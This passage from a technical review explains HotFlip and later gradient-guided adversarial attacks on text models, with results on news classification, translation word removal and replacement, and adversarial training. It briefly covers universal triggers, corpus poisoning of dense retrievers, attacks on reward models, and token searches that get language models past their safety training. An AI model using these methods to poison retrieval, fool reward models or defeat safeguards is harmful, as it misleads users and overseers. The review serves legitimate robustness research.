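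Lei and colleagues designed their own attack to account for such joint effects. At each step, they used the size of the gradient to pick five words, tried combinations of replacements for them, and kept the combination with the best true score. When the attack could replace up to 20% of the words, it fooled a convolutional classifier on 45.4% of news articles. Greedy replacement of one word at a time, using true scores, succeeded on 28.4%, and a method that used only the first-order estimate succeeded on 12.8%. The three methods ranked in the same order on spam and on restaurant and business reviews. However, the classifier ran with 5% dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Lei and colleagues point out that this noise can hide the effect of changing one word, which gives an advantage to an attack that changes five together.

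The most systematic comparison of greedy and beam search covers word replacements without gradients. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, held the set of allowed replacements fixed and changed only the search. They ranked candidates by running the model and reading off the probability of the correct label. Against BERT, a widely used language model, on Yelp reviews with one of three sets of synonyms, they found:

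- Greedy search succeeded on 39.5% of texts, with an average of 810 queries per successful attack.
- A beam of width 4 succeeded on 42.0%, with 2,857 queries.
- A beam of width 8 succeeded on 42.7%, with 5,546 queries.

Across the 15 combinations of model, dataset and synonym set that Yoo and colleagues report, widening the beam from one to eight raised the success rate by 0.2 to 6.4 percentage points and slightly reduced the number of words changed. They suggest that attacks on transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, may be approximately submodular, which would explain the small gains, but they leave the question to future work.

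They recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two. For longer texts, they suggest ranking the words by importance once and replacing them in that order, because beam search without gradients has to test every word again at each step. An attacker with gradients has less reason to follow this advice, since one backward pass scores every position in the text.

Beam search can also give the attacker several successful texts to choose from. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes a word-level search that continues until it finds a set number of successful texts, then returns the one closest in meaning to the original. The paper argues that greedy search can change words unnecessarily.

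### From characters to tokens

The estimate needs only an embedding for each possible replacement, so it works for words and word pieces as well as characters. Ebrahimi and colleagues had already tried it on whole words. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used it to find triggers, which are short sequences of tokens that cause a chosen error when added to almost any input. They start with a sequence such as "the the the" and average the gradient over a batch of texts. For each position, they rank every token in the vocabulary by the same score used for character flips. The loss here measures how far the model is from the attacker's chosen answer, so the lowest scores are best. They then compute the true loss on the batch for the top candidates, typically 20, and keep those with the lowest loss. The trigger "zoning tapping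 fiennes" reduced a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

Wallace and colleagues found that, as with HotFlip+, checking more candidates with the real model improved the results greatly. A wider beam made little or no difference for classification, but it helped a lot for reading comprehension, where the attacker wanted the model to give one particular answer. They also tried taking a small step along the gradient and moving to the nearest real token, but this took longer to converge.

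Later researchers often use the name HotFlip for a search that differs from the original. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) describes one such version for attacking dense retrievers, which are search systems that compare queries and passages as vectors. The attacker adds a passage to the collection, intended to appear in the results for many queries. This version of HotFlip picks a random position in the passage, tests the 150 tokens with the best estimates there, and makes the best change if it improves the attack. If no change at any position helps, the search keeps testing the same candidates.

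Their alternative takes the top five tokens at each of 30 positions, which is also 150 candidates, and tries the next five at each position if none helps. This raised the success rate against one retriever by 15 and 17 percentage points on two sets of questions. In their measurements, the gradient ranked the actual best token first only 9% of the time but in the top ten 58% of the time, so testing a shortlist helps. The original HotFlip already compared all positions, so the improvement is over the version that picks positions at random.

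In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) run a much larger search to attack retrievers, rerankers (which reorder search results) and reward models (which score a language model's answers). They keep 16 texts in the beam and test 16 token swaps for each, so the model scores 256 candidates per step, for up to 512 steps. Up to eight texts from the previous step can stay in the beam, which lets the search abandon swaps that turn out badly. They warn that a model can look more robust than it is when the attacker runs a smaller search. For adversarial training, they use swaps from a single step, much as Ebrahimi and colleagues use one-shot attacks. Researchers have also used gradient-guided token swaps to find prompts that make language models give harmful answers despite their safety training.

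Some searches don't use gradients. Cardoso and colleagues describe one called BEAST, which builds prompts by adding tokens drawn from the language model's predictions and keeps the prompts with the lowest loss. Each forward pass scores a prompt and gives the probabilities for its next token.

The estimate is also used outside attacks. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) applies greedy HotFlip to the written reasoning of a language model, so that a second model trained on the text without permission learns less from it. The loss is the second model's error on a test set. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses the estimate to divide a reward model's single score for an answer among the answer's tokens. For each token, it takes the dot product of the reward's gradient with the difference between the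 token's embedding and a fixed baseline embedding. A positive result means the token raised the reward.

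## The news classifier: attack, human readers and retraining

The main HotFlip experiment uses AG's News, a collection of short news items in four equal classes (World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech), with 120,000 texts for training and 7,600 for testing. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a CharCNN-LSTM with 1,000 filters, each spanning six characters, and two LSTM layers of 500 units. It mislabelled 8.27% of the clean test texts, outperforming a very deep convolutional network that had some of the best published results at the time.

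### The attack

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a tenth of the test set using flips, insertions and deletions, with a beam size of 10 and a limit of 10% of the characters. To protect the meaning, they barred any edit that produces another word in the vocabulary. The attacker can't turn "mood" into "moon" but can turn it into "mooP", as in the Soweto item from the start of this report. The rule doesn't block real words that are missing from the vocabulary. One of the paper's examples deletes a letter from "ships" to make "hips", presumably because "hips" wasn't in the vocabulary.

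In another news item, about the British politician Gordon Brown, replacing the first p in "opposition" with a capital B ("oBposition") changed the classifier's prediction from World, with 75% confidence, to Business, with 94% confidence.

An attack succeeded if the classifier gave a wrong label with confidence at or above a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, the attack succeeded on more than 90% of the texts. At 0.5, it changed an average of 4.18% of the characters, which is about eight characters in a text of 200 and less than half the budget. Most texts therefore probably needed more than one edit. About 80% of the edits were flips, and there were twice as many deletions as insertions.

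Greedy search with the same gradients did worse. The other baseline, a black-box attacker called Key*, did much less damage than HotFlip. It extends an attack by Belinkov and Bisk that replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, allowing any character in the alphabet instead. Key* makes random changes, queries the classifier and proceeds greedily.

This comparison shows that the choice of edits matters, but it doesn't show that the attacker needs gradients. Exact search doesn't use them, and on short texts it found more successful single flips than the gradient method did, though the gradient method is faster.

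### What the reader study measured

A classifier's error on a news item is weak evidence against it if the edits made the item unreadable. To test whether people could still classify the edited texts, Ebrahimi and colleagues took 600 items that the classifier had labelled correctly, 150 from each class, and edited half of them until the classifier got them wrong. At least three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled each item. Their median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean texts and 85.71% on the attacked ones. By design, the classifier's accuracy was 100% on the clean texts and 0% on the attacked ones.

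This is good evidence that people can still recognise the topic. The paper concludes that the edits "rarely alter the meaning of a sentence", which is a broader claim than the test supports. Someone choosing between four topics can often rely on a few intact words. An item that mentions a striker and a penalty is about sport, even if the reader can no longer tell who won. Readers could therefore label an attacked text correctly and still misread a name or a number in it. The vocabulary rule does little to prevent this, since changing one digit can produce a different number that isn't in the vocabulary.

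The study also didn't measure whether readers noticed the edits. They probably did, because a short news item with eight wrong characters looks odd.

The drop of 1.78 percentage points is uncertain. The clean and attacked groups contained different news items, which could account for some of the difference. If each figure were an average over 900 independent judgements, the difference would have a margin of error of about three points, so the results would be compatible with no drop or with a drop of nearly five points. The true margin is probably wider, because several people judged each item and their judgements aren't independent.

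A small average drop can also hide a few badly garbled texts. If readers could only guess on eight or nine of the 300 attacked texts, that alone would lower their average accuracy by about 1.78 points. Any of these drops would still be tiny compared with the classifier's.

### Retraining on attacked texts

HotFlip is fast enough to use during training. At each training step, Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked the current version of the classifier and added the attacked texts to the batch. They used a simpler attack than in the main experiment, with one-shot search and no insertions or deletions, which take much longer to generate. It flipped 20% of the characters in each text, a share they chose by checking accuracy on held-out data.

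They compared this with two other kinds of training. One added texts with random flips from Key*. The other used embedding noise, following Miyato and colleagues, and shifted the embeddings by

r = ε · g / ‖g‖

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to all the embeddings in the text, and ε sets the size of the shift. Embedding noise can move every character's embedding a little, while a flip moves one character's embedding all the way to another's. Miyato and colleagues had used word embeddings, so Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted the method to characters and limited the noise according to the size of the embeddings in each word.

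They then attacked all four classifiers on the full test set. The attacker could make only flips, but used beam search and didn't have to reach any particular confidence. According to Ebrahimi and colleagues' conference poster, the success rate counts only texts that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. The last column of this table combines the two reported figures to give the share of all test texts that the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

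| Training | Error on clean texts | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean texts only | 8.27% | 98.16% | 1.7% |
| Random flips added | 8.60% | 95.63% | 4.0% |
| Embedding noise | 8.03% | 87.43% | 11.6% |
| HotFlip flips added | 7.65% | 69.32% | 28.3% |

HotFlip training gave the best result in every column. It even reduced errors on clean texts, by about 47 out of 7,600. The paper gives one figure per method and doesn't report repeated training runs, so some of this improvement could be luck.

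Training on random flips barely helped against the attack and slightly increased the error on clean text. This is probably because most random flips do little harm, so the classifier seldom sees the letter sequences an attacker would use. Similarly, when Miyato and colleagues trained on film reviews with perturbed embeddings, every version that used the gradient had a lower error than every version that used random noise.

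### Why 69% of attacks still succeed

Ebrahimi and colleagues call the remaining error unacceptable and attribute it mainly to the difference between the two attackers. The training attacker's one-shot search can't account for how flips interact, so it misses combinations that the test-time attacker can find with beam search. Ebrahimi and colleagues point to the same problem in computer vision, where the strongest attacks are too slow to use in training and can break models trained on weaker ones.

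This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a classifier with beam search. Later work gives some indication of how much a stronger training attack helps. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) trained the text encoder of CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as vectors in a shared space. They wanted a caption with one changed character to keep nearly the same vector as the original. Their training attack, LEAF, doesn't use gradients. It tries putting a space at several random positions, picks the position with the highest loss, and then tries several random characters there.

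They tested the encoder by using it to classify AG's News items under a thorough one-edit attack. For a small version of CLIP, training with LEAF gave an accuracy of 59.8% under attack. Training with the thorough attack gave 60.2%, but each batch took 118 seconds to attack, compared with about 3 seconds for LEAF. Training with the weaker attack therefore made the encoder almost as robust. However, a one-edit attack involves no interactions between edits, so this test doesn't show the effect of one-shot search's main weakness.

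The size of the attacker's budget may also matter. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020) tested a different character-level classifier on AG's News with a much more limited attacker. In one setting, the attacker could make up to two swaps and replace up to two letters with their neighbours on the keyboard, all within the first 35 characters. Two other settings allowed deletions or insertions instead of swaps, within the first 30 characters. These limits left few enough versions of each text to test them all, and a text counted as correct only if the classifier labelled every version correctly.

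| Training | Accuracy on clean texts | Worst case: swaps and replacements | Worst case: deletions and replacements | Worst case: insertions and replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean texts only | 87.5% | 60.1% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Random edits added | 87.4–87.8% | 68.2% | 69.4% | 69.7% |
| HotFlip edits added | 85.8–86.8% | 84.9% | 82.7% | 82.6% |

HotFlip training brought worst-case accuracy to within about four points of clean accuracy, even though the test attack tried every allowed edit. In the original experiment, the attacker could use any character at any position and make up to 20 edits in a text of 200 characters. That freedom probably accounts for part of the 69%. But the later training used HotFlip with a beam, so the better result could also come from a stronger training attack. The two experiments differ in too many ways to separate these explanations.

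The table also shows that HotFlip training lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 to 1.7 points, a drop that didn't appear in the original experiment. HotFlip training therefore doesn't always improve performance on clean text.

Gradient masking is another reason to be careful with the 69% figure. Training can make a model's gradients less useful to an attacker without making the model much harder to fool. Drichel, Meyer and Meyer (2024), in *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification*, note that many proposed defences turned out to rely on this effect. If it happened to the retrained news classifier, a search without gradients could succeed on more than 69% of texts. Masking seems to have been small in the 2020 experiment, where worst-case accuracy after HotFlip training was at most 3.3 points below accuracy under the HotFlip attack. Ebrahimi and colleagues report no such check for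 their retrained classifier.

### Random edits can help more than the success rate suggests

Training on random edits helped more in later experiments than in the original one. In the 2020 experiment, random edits improved worst-case accuracy by 7 to 11 points, compared with 20 to 25 points for HotFlip edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that training CLIP on random single edits raised its accuracy under attack by 9.9 points, while searching for harmful edits raised it by 18.7. In these tests, random edits therefore gave roughly a third to a half of the improvement that deliberately harmful edits gave. On the original news classifier, random edits lowered the attack's success rate by only 2.5 points, while HotFlip flips lowered it by almost 29.

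One possible explanation is that the success rate is a poor measure when the attacker has a large budget. Fooling a classifier might take twice as many edits after retraining, but the attack will still succeed if those edits fit within the budget. Tamber and colleagues saw this with dense retrievers. A HotFlip attack on tokens succeeded every time, both before and after training on simple character and word edits, but the average number of steps it took rose from 16.2 to 20.3. The HotFlip paper reports only success rates for the retrained classifiers, so we can't tell whether random flips had a similar effect.

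Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tested a version of the vocabulary rule. When their training attack could create new English words, the encoder became worse at its original task of matching text to images, and its accuracy on a standard image test fell from 74.7% to 65.5%. Forbidding new words avoided most of this loss. The loss probably occurs because an edit that turns one word into another can change what the caption describes, and the training then teaches the encoder to ignore the difference. A vocabulary rule may therefore help HotFlip training preserve clean accuracy as well as meaning.

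### Real edits and embedding noise in later tests

Embedding noise reduced the attack's success on the news classifier by 11 points. Later studies have compared embedding noise with training on real edits in several other kinds of model.

Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, explain why embedding noise may do little against misspellings. Their model, DeBERTa-v3, processes text as tokens instead of characters, so deleting a letter can split a word into different tokens. The resulting embeddings may lie far outside the small region that the noise covers. They therefore applied embedding noise to part of each training batch and made single-character edits to the rest. They chose these edits with the same kind of first-order estimate as HotFlip, using the gradient they had already computed for the noise.

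They trained the model on 1,000 examples to classify how two words are related, then tested it on words with random typos:

| Training | Clean | Deleted character | Swapped characters | Doubled character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean texts only | 89.8% | 60.7% | 56.8% | 68.5% |
| Random embedding noise | 89.1% | 61.2% | 57.2% | 69.4% |
| Gradient-based embedding noise | 89.8% | 60.8% | 57.2% | 68.7% |
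| Gradient-based noise and character edits | 89.6% | 65.1% | 62.8% | 72.5% |

Neither kind of noise alone improved accuracy by even one point on any kind of typo, while adding real edits improved it by about four to six points. But this comparison doesn't include training on random character edits, so the improvement might have come simply from training on misspellings, whether or not they were chosen using the gradient. The test also used random typos, which are easier to withstand than a deliberate attack.

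Tamber and colleagues did test against deliberate attacks. They trained text-scoring models (retrievers, rerankers and reward models) with embedding noise, simple character and word edits, or token swaps chosen by HotFlip, then attacked each model with a much longer HotFlip search. The attack on reward models succeeded 95.3% of the time without adversarial training, 92.7% after embedding noise, 88.0% after simple edits and 68.3% after HotFlip training. The order was the same for rerankers, but the differences were smaller. All attacks on retrievers succeeded, though retrievers trained with embedding noise required the fewest extra steps.

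Embedding noise protected the news classifier more than random flips did, but it protected the retrievers and rerankers less than simple edits did. It still gave the retrievers and rerankers a lower loss on clean validation data than any other method, which fits its original purpose of helping a model generalise.

The study by Drichel and colleagues is closer to the original experiment because it uses a character-level classifier. Networks of infected computers often contact their operators through domain names that an algorithm generates, and the classifier tries to recognise these names. The study compared training on altered embeddings, training on altered domain names, and alternating between the two. Many of the altered names were made by attacking the embeddings and then replacing each altered embedding with a nearby character.

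Training on embeddings often protected the classifier better against these rounded attacks than training on real names did. For one attack, 31% of malicious names got past the classifier after training on embeddings, compared with 61% after training on real names. But for an attack that makes the smallest possible change to the embeddings, 96% got past after training on embeddings, compared with 25% after training on real names. On average over all the white-box attacks that produced real names, alternating between the two kinds of training worked best, and training on embeddings alone worked worst.

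Adversarial training did not stop HotFlip. Before any such training, a single flip got 94% of malicious names past the classifier. The figure was 99% after training on real names and 96% after alternating training. HotFlip supplied only a seventh of the real altered names used in training, which may be one reason for the poor result. The attacker also had more freedom than an attacker of news texts, because nobody normally reads these domain names, so Drichel and colleagues didn't require the altered names to resemble the originals.

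## The translation model: removing or replacing a chosen word

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook photo of himself beside a bulldozer, which he had captioned "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's translation system rendered the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to a Haaretz report excerpted in Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017). *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post* (Magid, 2017) reports that no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest, and that the bulldozer added to the suspicion because attackers had used such vehicles before. The police discovered the mistake while questioning the man and released him.

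Nobody had attacked the translation system. Ebrahimi and colleagues, who open their translation paper with this case, think the system confused the greeting with a word that differs by one character. Commenters on Language Log were less sure. Some suggested a one-letter confusion with the verb for "slaughter". Another suggested that a dropped letter had produced a word for "hurt", and another pointed to a rare dictionary sense of the correct word, "to attack in the morning". Whatever the cause, the harm came from the specific words the system produced. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that "attack them" is a much worse translation of "good morning" than "fish bicycle". Both get the same BLEU score, because neither shares a word with the correct translation.

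They therefore study three kinds of attack. An untargeted attack is meant only to make the translation bad. A controlled attack is meant to remove one chosen word from the translation, and a targeted attack is meant to replace that word with another chosen word.

### The translators

Ebrahimi and colleagues trained three models to translate TED talk transcripts into English, using 235,000 sentence pairs for French, 210,000 for German and 122,000 for Czech. Each test set has about 1,100 sentences. The encoder is the CharCNN-LSTM. The decoder's vocabulary ranges from 49,000 to 69,000 English words across the three models. The decoder uses attention, a mechanism that lets it weight the source words differently at each step.

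As in the news experiment, the attacker isn't allowed to turn one known word into another. If the German "Nacht" (night) became "nackt" (naked), any good translator would correctly write "nude".

At each step, the decoder computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary. Greedy decoding picks the most probable word. Translation systems usually keep a beam of several partial translations instead, because the best first word doesn't always lead to the best sentence. The attacker in these experiments always computes gradients with greedy decoding. With a beam, the final translation depends on which partial translations survive each step, and an ordinary gradient doesn't account for this. Some decoders can carry gradients along the paths in the beam, but they require more computation. Ebrahimi and colleagues consider correct gradients especially important when the attack aims at a particular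 word.

For the comparison of attackers, the translator under attack also used greedy decoding, so the results for removing and replacing words apply to a greedy translator. Beam search might avoid some of the errors, but it offers little protection against untargeted attacks. In the retraining experiments, the translator used a beam of 4, and gradient-chosen edits still lowered the BLEU of the ordinary models to between 5 and 6.

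### Misspelling every word

The untargeted attack maximises the loss on the whole correct translation, using one-shot search to make one edit in every word. The black-box attacker makes the same kind of edit in every word but chooses it at random. This table gives the BLEU scores for flips and swaps. The clean-text scores use a decoding beam of 4 and the others use greedy decoding, so the drop in the table is slightly too large.

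| Source language | Clean text | Flips, gradient | Flips, random | Swaps, gradient | Swaps, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 37.54 | 4.27 | 6.98 | 4.87 | 5.20 |
| German | 31.81 | 4.50 | 6.87 | 4.94 | 4.74 |
| Czech | 26.44 | 4.31 | 6.09 | 6.05 | 5.82 |

Every attack ruins the translation, and using the gradient to choose the edits adds little. Compared with random edits, it lowers BLEU by a further 1.8 to 2.7 points for flips and 0.1 to 1.2 points for insertions and deletions. For swaps in German and Czech, random edits do slightly more damage.

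Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the larger gain for flips to the number of options. A ten-letter word has only nine swaps of adjacent letters, but with an alphabet of 96 characters it has 950 flips, and a random choice among so many is likely to miss the most damaging ones. The number of options doesn't explain why the gradient did worse than chance for swaps, but that gap is only about 0.2 points and could be luck. The gradient's estimates are also less reliable when every word changes at once. And the attack maximises the loss, which BLEU doesn't measure directly. Once a translation has almost nothing in common with the reference, a higher loss can't lower its BLEU much further.

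From these results, Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that untargeted attacks are a poor way to compare attackers on a system as brittle as a translator, and they propose giving the attacker a specific goal. Their argument is convincing for attacks that misspell every word. An untargeted attack limited to one or two edits might also have shown a difference between the two attackers, because most of the sentence would stay intact and the position of the edits would matter more. They don't report such a test.

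### Removing a word

For a controlled attack, the attacker replaces the loss on the whole translation with the loss on one word, t:

J(x, t) = −log p(t)

where p(t) is the probability the decoder gives to t at its place in the translation. The edits are scored as before, and the attacker uses greedy search with a budget of 20% of the characters. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that someone might use such an attack to protect privacy, by making sensitive information hard to translate, or to corrupt the meaning of a text by removing words like "not" or "joked".

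The attacker doesn't need to know which source word produced t. If p(t) depends mainly on one source word, the largest gradients will tend to be at that word's letters. In one German sentence, about a woman called Auguste who entered a medical institution in 1901, the attacker wanted to remove her name from the translation. Inserting two letters to make "Afuiguste" changed the name in the translation from "Augustine" to "Rutgers". The rest of the translation stayed the same, including two existing errors, "1931" instead of 1901 and "France" instead of Frankfurt.

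In another example, the attacker removed a swear word from the translation by changing "verdammt" to "öberdammt", which takes one flip and one insertion. This changed the end of the translation from "so damn, so damn, so damn" to "so much of all, so much of all that need to be". A German reader could probably still recognise both source words.

The black-box attacker randomly picks and applies one of the four kinds of edit. The next table gives the average number of edits and the number of queries to the model. The average covers only attacks that removed the word, regardless of what happened to the rest of the translation, while the query count also includes failed attacks.

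| Source language | Edits, gradient | Edits, random | Queries, gradient | Queries, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.9 | 7.7 | 2,300 | 8,900 |
| German | 1.9 | 6.5 | 1,900 | 7,800 |
| Czech | 1.5 | 5.3 | 1,200 | 6,100 |

The gradient attack removed the word more often than the random attack and needed about a quarter as many edits on average. Each average covers only that attack's successes, so the comparison may understate the gradient attack's advantage. The random attack's successes probably include a larger share of easy sentences, where almost any edit near the right word is enough.

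The query counts look like totals for the whole test set, because greedy search runs the model about once per edit and would not need thousands of queries for one sentence. If so, the gradient attack used about two queries per sentence in French and the random attack about eight. The Czech figures don't quite fit, since 1,200 queries for about 1,100 sentences is too few for 1.5 edits per success. Perhaps the attacker skipped some sentences. The gradient attack also needs backward passes and must sort its estimates, and Ebrahimi and colleagues found that the two attacks took about the same time.

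A random attacker is a weak baseline, though. In a sentence of 20 words, only about one random edit in 20 falls on any particular word, so the gradient's advantage could come more from finding the right word than from choosing the letters. An attacker who knew some German, or had a dictionary, could find "verdammt" without a gradient and then make random edits to it. Ebrahimi and colleagues didn't test that attacker, so their results don't separate the benefit of choosing the word from the benefit of choosing the misspelling.

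### What counts as success

Removing one word is easy if the attacker doesn't mind turning the whole translation into nonsense. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore compare the new translation with an ideal one. Let T be the original translation, T_adv the translation of the attacked text, and T_p a copy of T in which a placeholder replaces the chosen word. An attack succeeds if

BLEU(T, T_adv) / BLEU(T, T_p) ≥ α

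where α is a threshold that sets how much of the rest must survive. The success rate is the share of all test sentences that meet this condition. The comparison is with the model's own original translation, not a human one, so errors that were already there don't count against the attacker.

BLEU is the geometric mean of the shares of matching single words, pairs, triples and sequences of four. To see the scale of this ratio, suppose that T has ten different words and the attacker removes the fifth. In T_p, 9 of 10 words match, as do 7 of 9 pairs, 5 of 8 triples and 3 of 7 sequences of four, so its BLEU is about 66 out of 100. If T_adv has one other wrong word next to the removed one, its BLEU falls to about 53 and the ratio to 0.80. The "öberdammt" attack has a ratio of 0.52, so it did considerably more collateral damage than in this example.

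The formula as printed is seriously flawed because it counts an attack that changes nothing as a success. If T_adv is identical to T, the numerator is 100, and in the ten-word example the ratio is 100/66, or about 1.5, which is higher than a perfect removal would score. The measure needs a separate check that the word is gone. Ebrahimi and colleagues don't include one in the definition, but they probably made one, because their edit counts cover only attacks that removed the word. The steep fall in success for harder replacement words also suggests a check, since without one, an attack that failed to produce the new word could still count as a success if it left the translation mostly intact.

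Short sentences cause another problem. In a seven-word translation, every four-word sequence includes the fourth word. If the attacker removes that word, none of these sequences match, and standard BLEU is zero even for T_p, so the ratio is undefined. Implementations often avoid this by adding a small amount to each count, but Ebrahimi and colleagues don't specify whether theirs does. They also don't explain how they chose the word to remove from each sentence. A rare name that depends on a single source word may be much easier to remove than a common word that the decoder can predict from the surrounding English words.

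The plot of success rate against α shows that the gradient attack is clearly more successful than the random one. This advantage is more convincing than in the untargeted test, because reducing the translation to nonsense does not count as a success here.

### Replacing a word

In the targeted attack, the attacker wants the translator to produce a chosen new word, t′. The attacker looks for edits that maximise −J(x, t′), which minimises the loss on t′ and so makes t′ more probable.

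A targeted attack is harder than removal because t′ must become more probable than every other word in the vocabulary. Suppose the decoder gives "therapist" a probability of 0.60, "doctor" 0.25 and "psychopath" 0.001. An edit that lowers "therapist" to 0.30 and raises "doctor" to 0.50 removes "therapist" from the translation, and would also complete a targeted attack with "doctor" as the new word. But the probability of "psychopath" would have to rise several hundredfold for the decoder to output it. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore use beam search for this attack, with an edit beam of 5 and the same budget.

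The attack chooses the replacement word t′ by probability rather than meaning. It ranks the vocabulary by the decoder's probabilities at the position of the word under attack and takes the nth most likely word as t′. With n = 2, the attacker only has to make the second most likely word the most likely. Success is measured as before, except that T_p now contains t′ in place of t.

Even with n = 2, the success rate was much lower than for removal, though the gradient attack clearly outperformed random edits. With n = 100, the success rate was less than a tenth of the rate for n = 2. The hundredth-ranked word is still near the top of a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so most words are probably even harder targets. Someone who wants a translation to contain "attack" can't rely on that word ranking among the top few.

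The model's second choice can still be a damaging word. In one German sentence from the paper, about a woman who has become a visible feminist, one insertion and one flip changed "Feministin" to "FbeminisMin". The model then replaced "feminist" with its second choice, "ruin". The rest of the translation didn't change, so the ratio was 1.00.

The best-known example is a sentence that introduces Dr Bob Childs as a violin maker and psychotherapist. The attacker changed "Psychotherapeut" to "Psy6hothearpeiut" to get "psychopath" into the translation. This takes three edits:

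- a flip from c to 6
- a swap of the adjacent letters r and a
- an insertion of i before the u

Before the attack, the model translated the description of him as "a wizard maker and a therapist's therapist", and afterwards as "a brick maker and a psychopath". "Wizard" became "brick" even though the attack left "Geigenbauer", the German word for violin maker, untouched. This can happen because the LSTM combines information from the whole sentence. The original translation was already poor, and it might be harder to make a better model output "psychopath". The misspelling is ugly, but most German readers could work out the intended word.

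Another attack aimed to replace "competition" with "throwaway", the 100th most likely word. The German sentence means that war is no longer a competition between states, as it used to be. The attacker changed the ten-letter "Wettbewerb" to the sixteen-letter "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt", and the translator wrote that war is no longer "a throwaway planet between states", with a ratio of 0.70.

The Levenshtein distance between the two German words is 14, so deleting "Wettbewerb" and leaving a gap would take fewer changes. The sentence has 81 characters, so the attacker was allowed about 16 edits and used most of them on this one word. A reader can see that a noun is missing but can't tell which one from the context, since "conflict" or "contract" would fit as well. It's hard to call "throwaway" a mistranslation of a string that has no meaning. A good translator might copy the string or leave it out,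 but no English word would be correct.

Neither the vocabulary rule nor the success measure rules out this attack. The rule blocks only known words, which random letters never form, and success is measured only on the English side. Ebrahimi and colleagues had tested whether people could still classify attacked news items, but they report no reader study for the translation attacks. They leave the question of which character changes least affect intelligibility to future work.

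### Checking that the source keeps its meaning

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, argue that earlier attacks on translators, including those of Ebrahimi and colleagues, had largely ignored this problem. Their criterion is that an attack should preserve the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the translation. To measure this, they add two numbers:

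S = s + d

Here s is the similarity between the original and attacked source texts, from 0 to 1, and d is the relative drop in the translation's score against a human reference. If S is above 1, the attack damaged the translation more than it damaged the source.

Michel and colleagues first had to choose a measure of similarity. They compared three automatic scores with annotators' ratings of sentence pairs, which ran from 0 (completely different meaning) to 5 (the same meaning, and both well formed). For English translations, BLEU had a correlation of 0.36 with the ratings, while chrF, which counts matching character sequences instead of whole words, had a correlation of 0.50. For French source texts, the correlations were 0.42 for BLEU and 0.59 for chrF. This is another reason to be cautious about measuring success by the BLEU of single sentences.

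They then attacked translators for the same three language pairs. The attack was untargeted and replaced up to three words in each sentence, chosen with the first-order estimate. In the first version, any word could replace any other. In the second, the new word had to be one of the ten whose embeddings were closest to the original's. The third allowed only misspellings made by swapping letters, or by repeating the last letter if no suitable swap existed. This table gives the results for German to English with a transformer that reads word pieces. The scores run from 0 to 100, so the threshold for the sum is 100.

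| Allowed replacements | Source similarity | Drop in translation score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 71.5 | 25.1 | 96.6 |
| Ten nearest | 75.9 | 18.6 | 94.5 |
| Misspellings | 87.1 | 18.4 | 105.5 |

The misspellings damaged the translation less than unrestricted replacements did, but they changed the source much less. They were the only kind of replacement with a sum above 100 for every model and language pair. This supports using character edits to attack translation models, as long as the edits are small. However, Michel and colleagues acknowledge that chrF favors misspellings, since a word with two swapped letters still shares most of its character sequences with the original. By another score, METEOR, the nearest-word replacements preserved the Czech and German sources better than the misspellings did.

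A similarity score for the whole sentence would not reveal the problem with "Wettbewerb", because the other words are intact. Michel and colleagues suggest adapting the measure for attacks that introduce a keyword, so that the target score depends on whether the keyword appears in the translation, and the source score on whether the attacker has written its equivalent into the source.

### Targeted attacks on words and word pieces

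Most later attacks on translators change whole words or word pieces. The letter-by-letter estimate doesn't carry over directly to a translator that reads word pieces, because a misspelling can change how a word splits. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2019) raise this objection to gradient search in *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, and also object to the computing it requires and its need for a good reference translation. They instead trained a separate network by trial and error to decide which tokens to replace. In an untargeted test on a Chinese-to-English transformer with word pieces, their attack lowered BLEU from 44.06 to 35.48, while a gradient search that changed 20% of the tokens lowered it to 35.52. People rated how well the attacked sources kept their meaning at 3.79 out of 5 for the trained attacker and 3.88 for gradient search. Gradient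 search was therefore still competitive on quality, and the trained attacker's main advantage was that it could work without reference translations.

Cheng and colleagues published a targeted attack called Seq2Sick in 2018. It changes the embeddings of source words to push chosen keywords into the translation, with a penalty that keeps most words unchanged. Its hinge loss stops pushing once the keyword's score is far enough above every other word's, whereas the loss used by Ebrahimi and colleagues keeps rewarding a higher probability even after the decoder has picked the word.

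White-box attacks require a model's parameters, which companies keep private for commercial translators. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace and colleagues (2020) trained their own models to imitate commercial systems, attacked the imitations with gradients, and then tried the same texts on the real systems. Targeted Flips, an attack aimed at a chosen word in the translation, produced the desired output on the imitations in more than three quarters of cases, usually by changing about 10% of the tokens. Of these attacks, 23% also worked on the commercial translator Systran.

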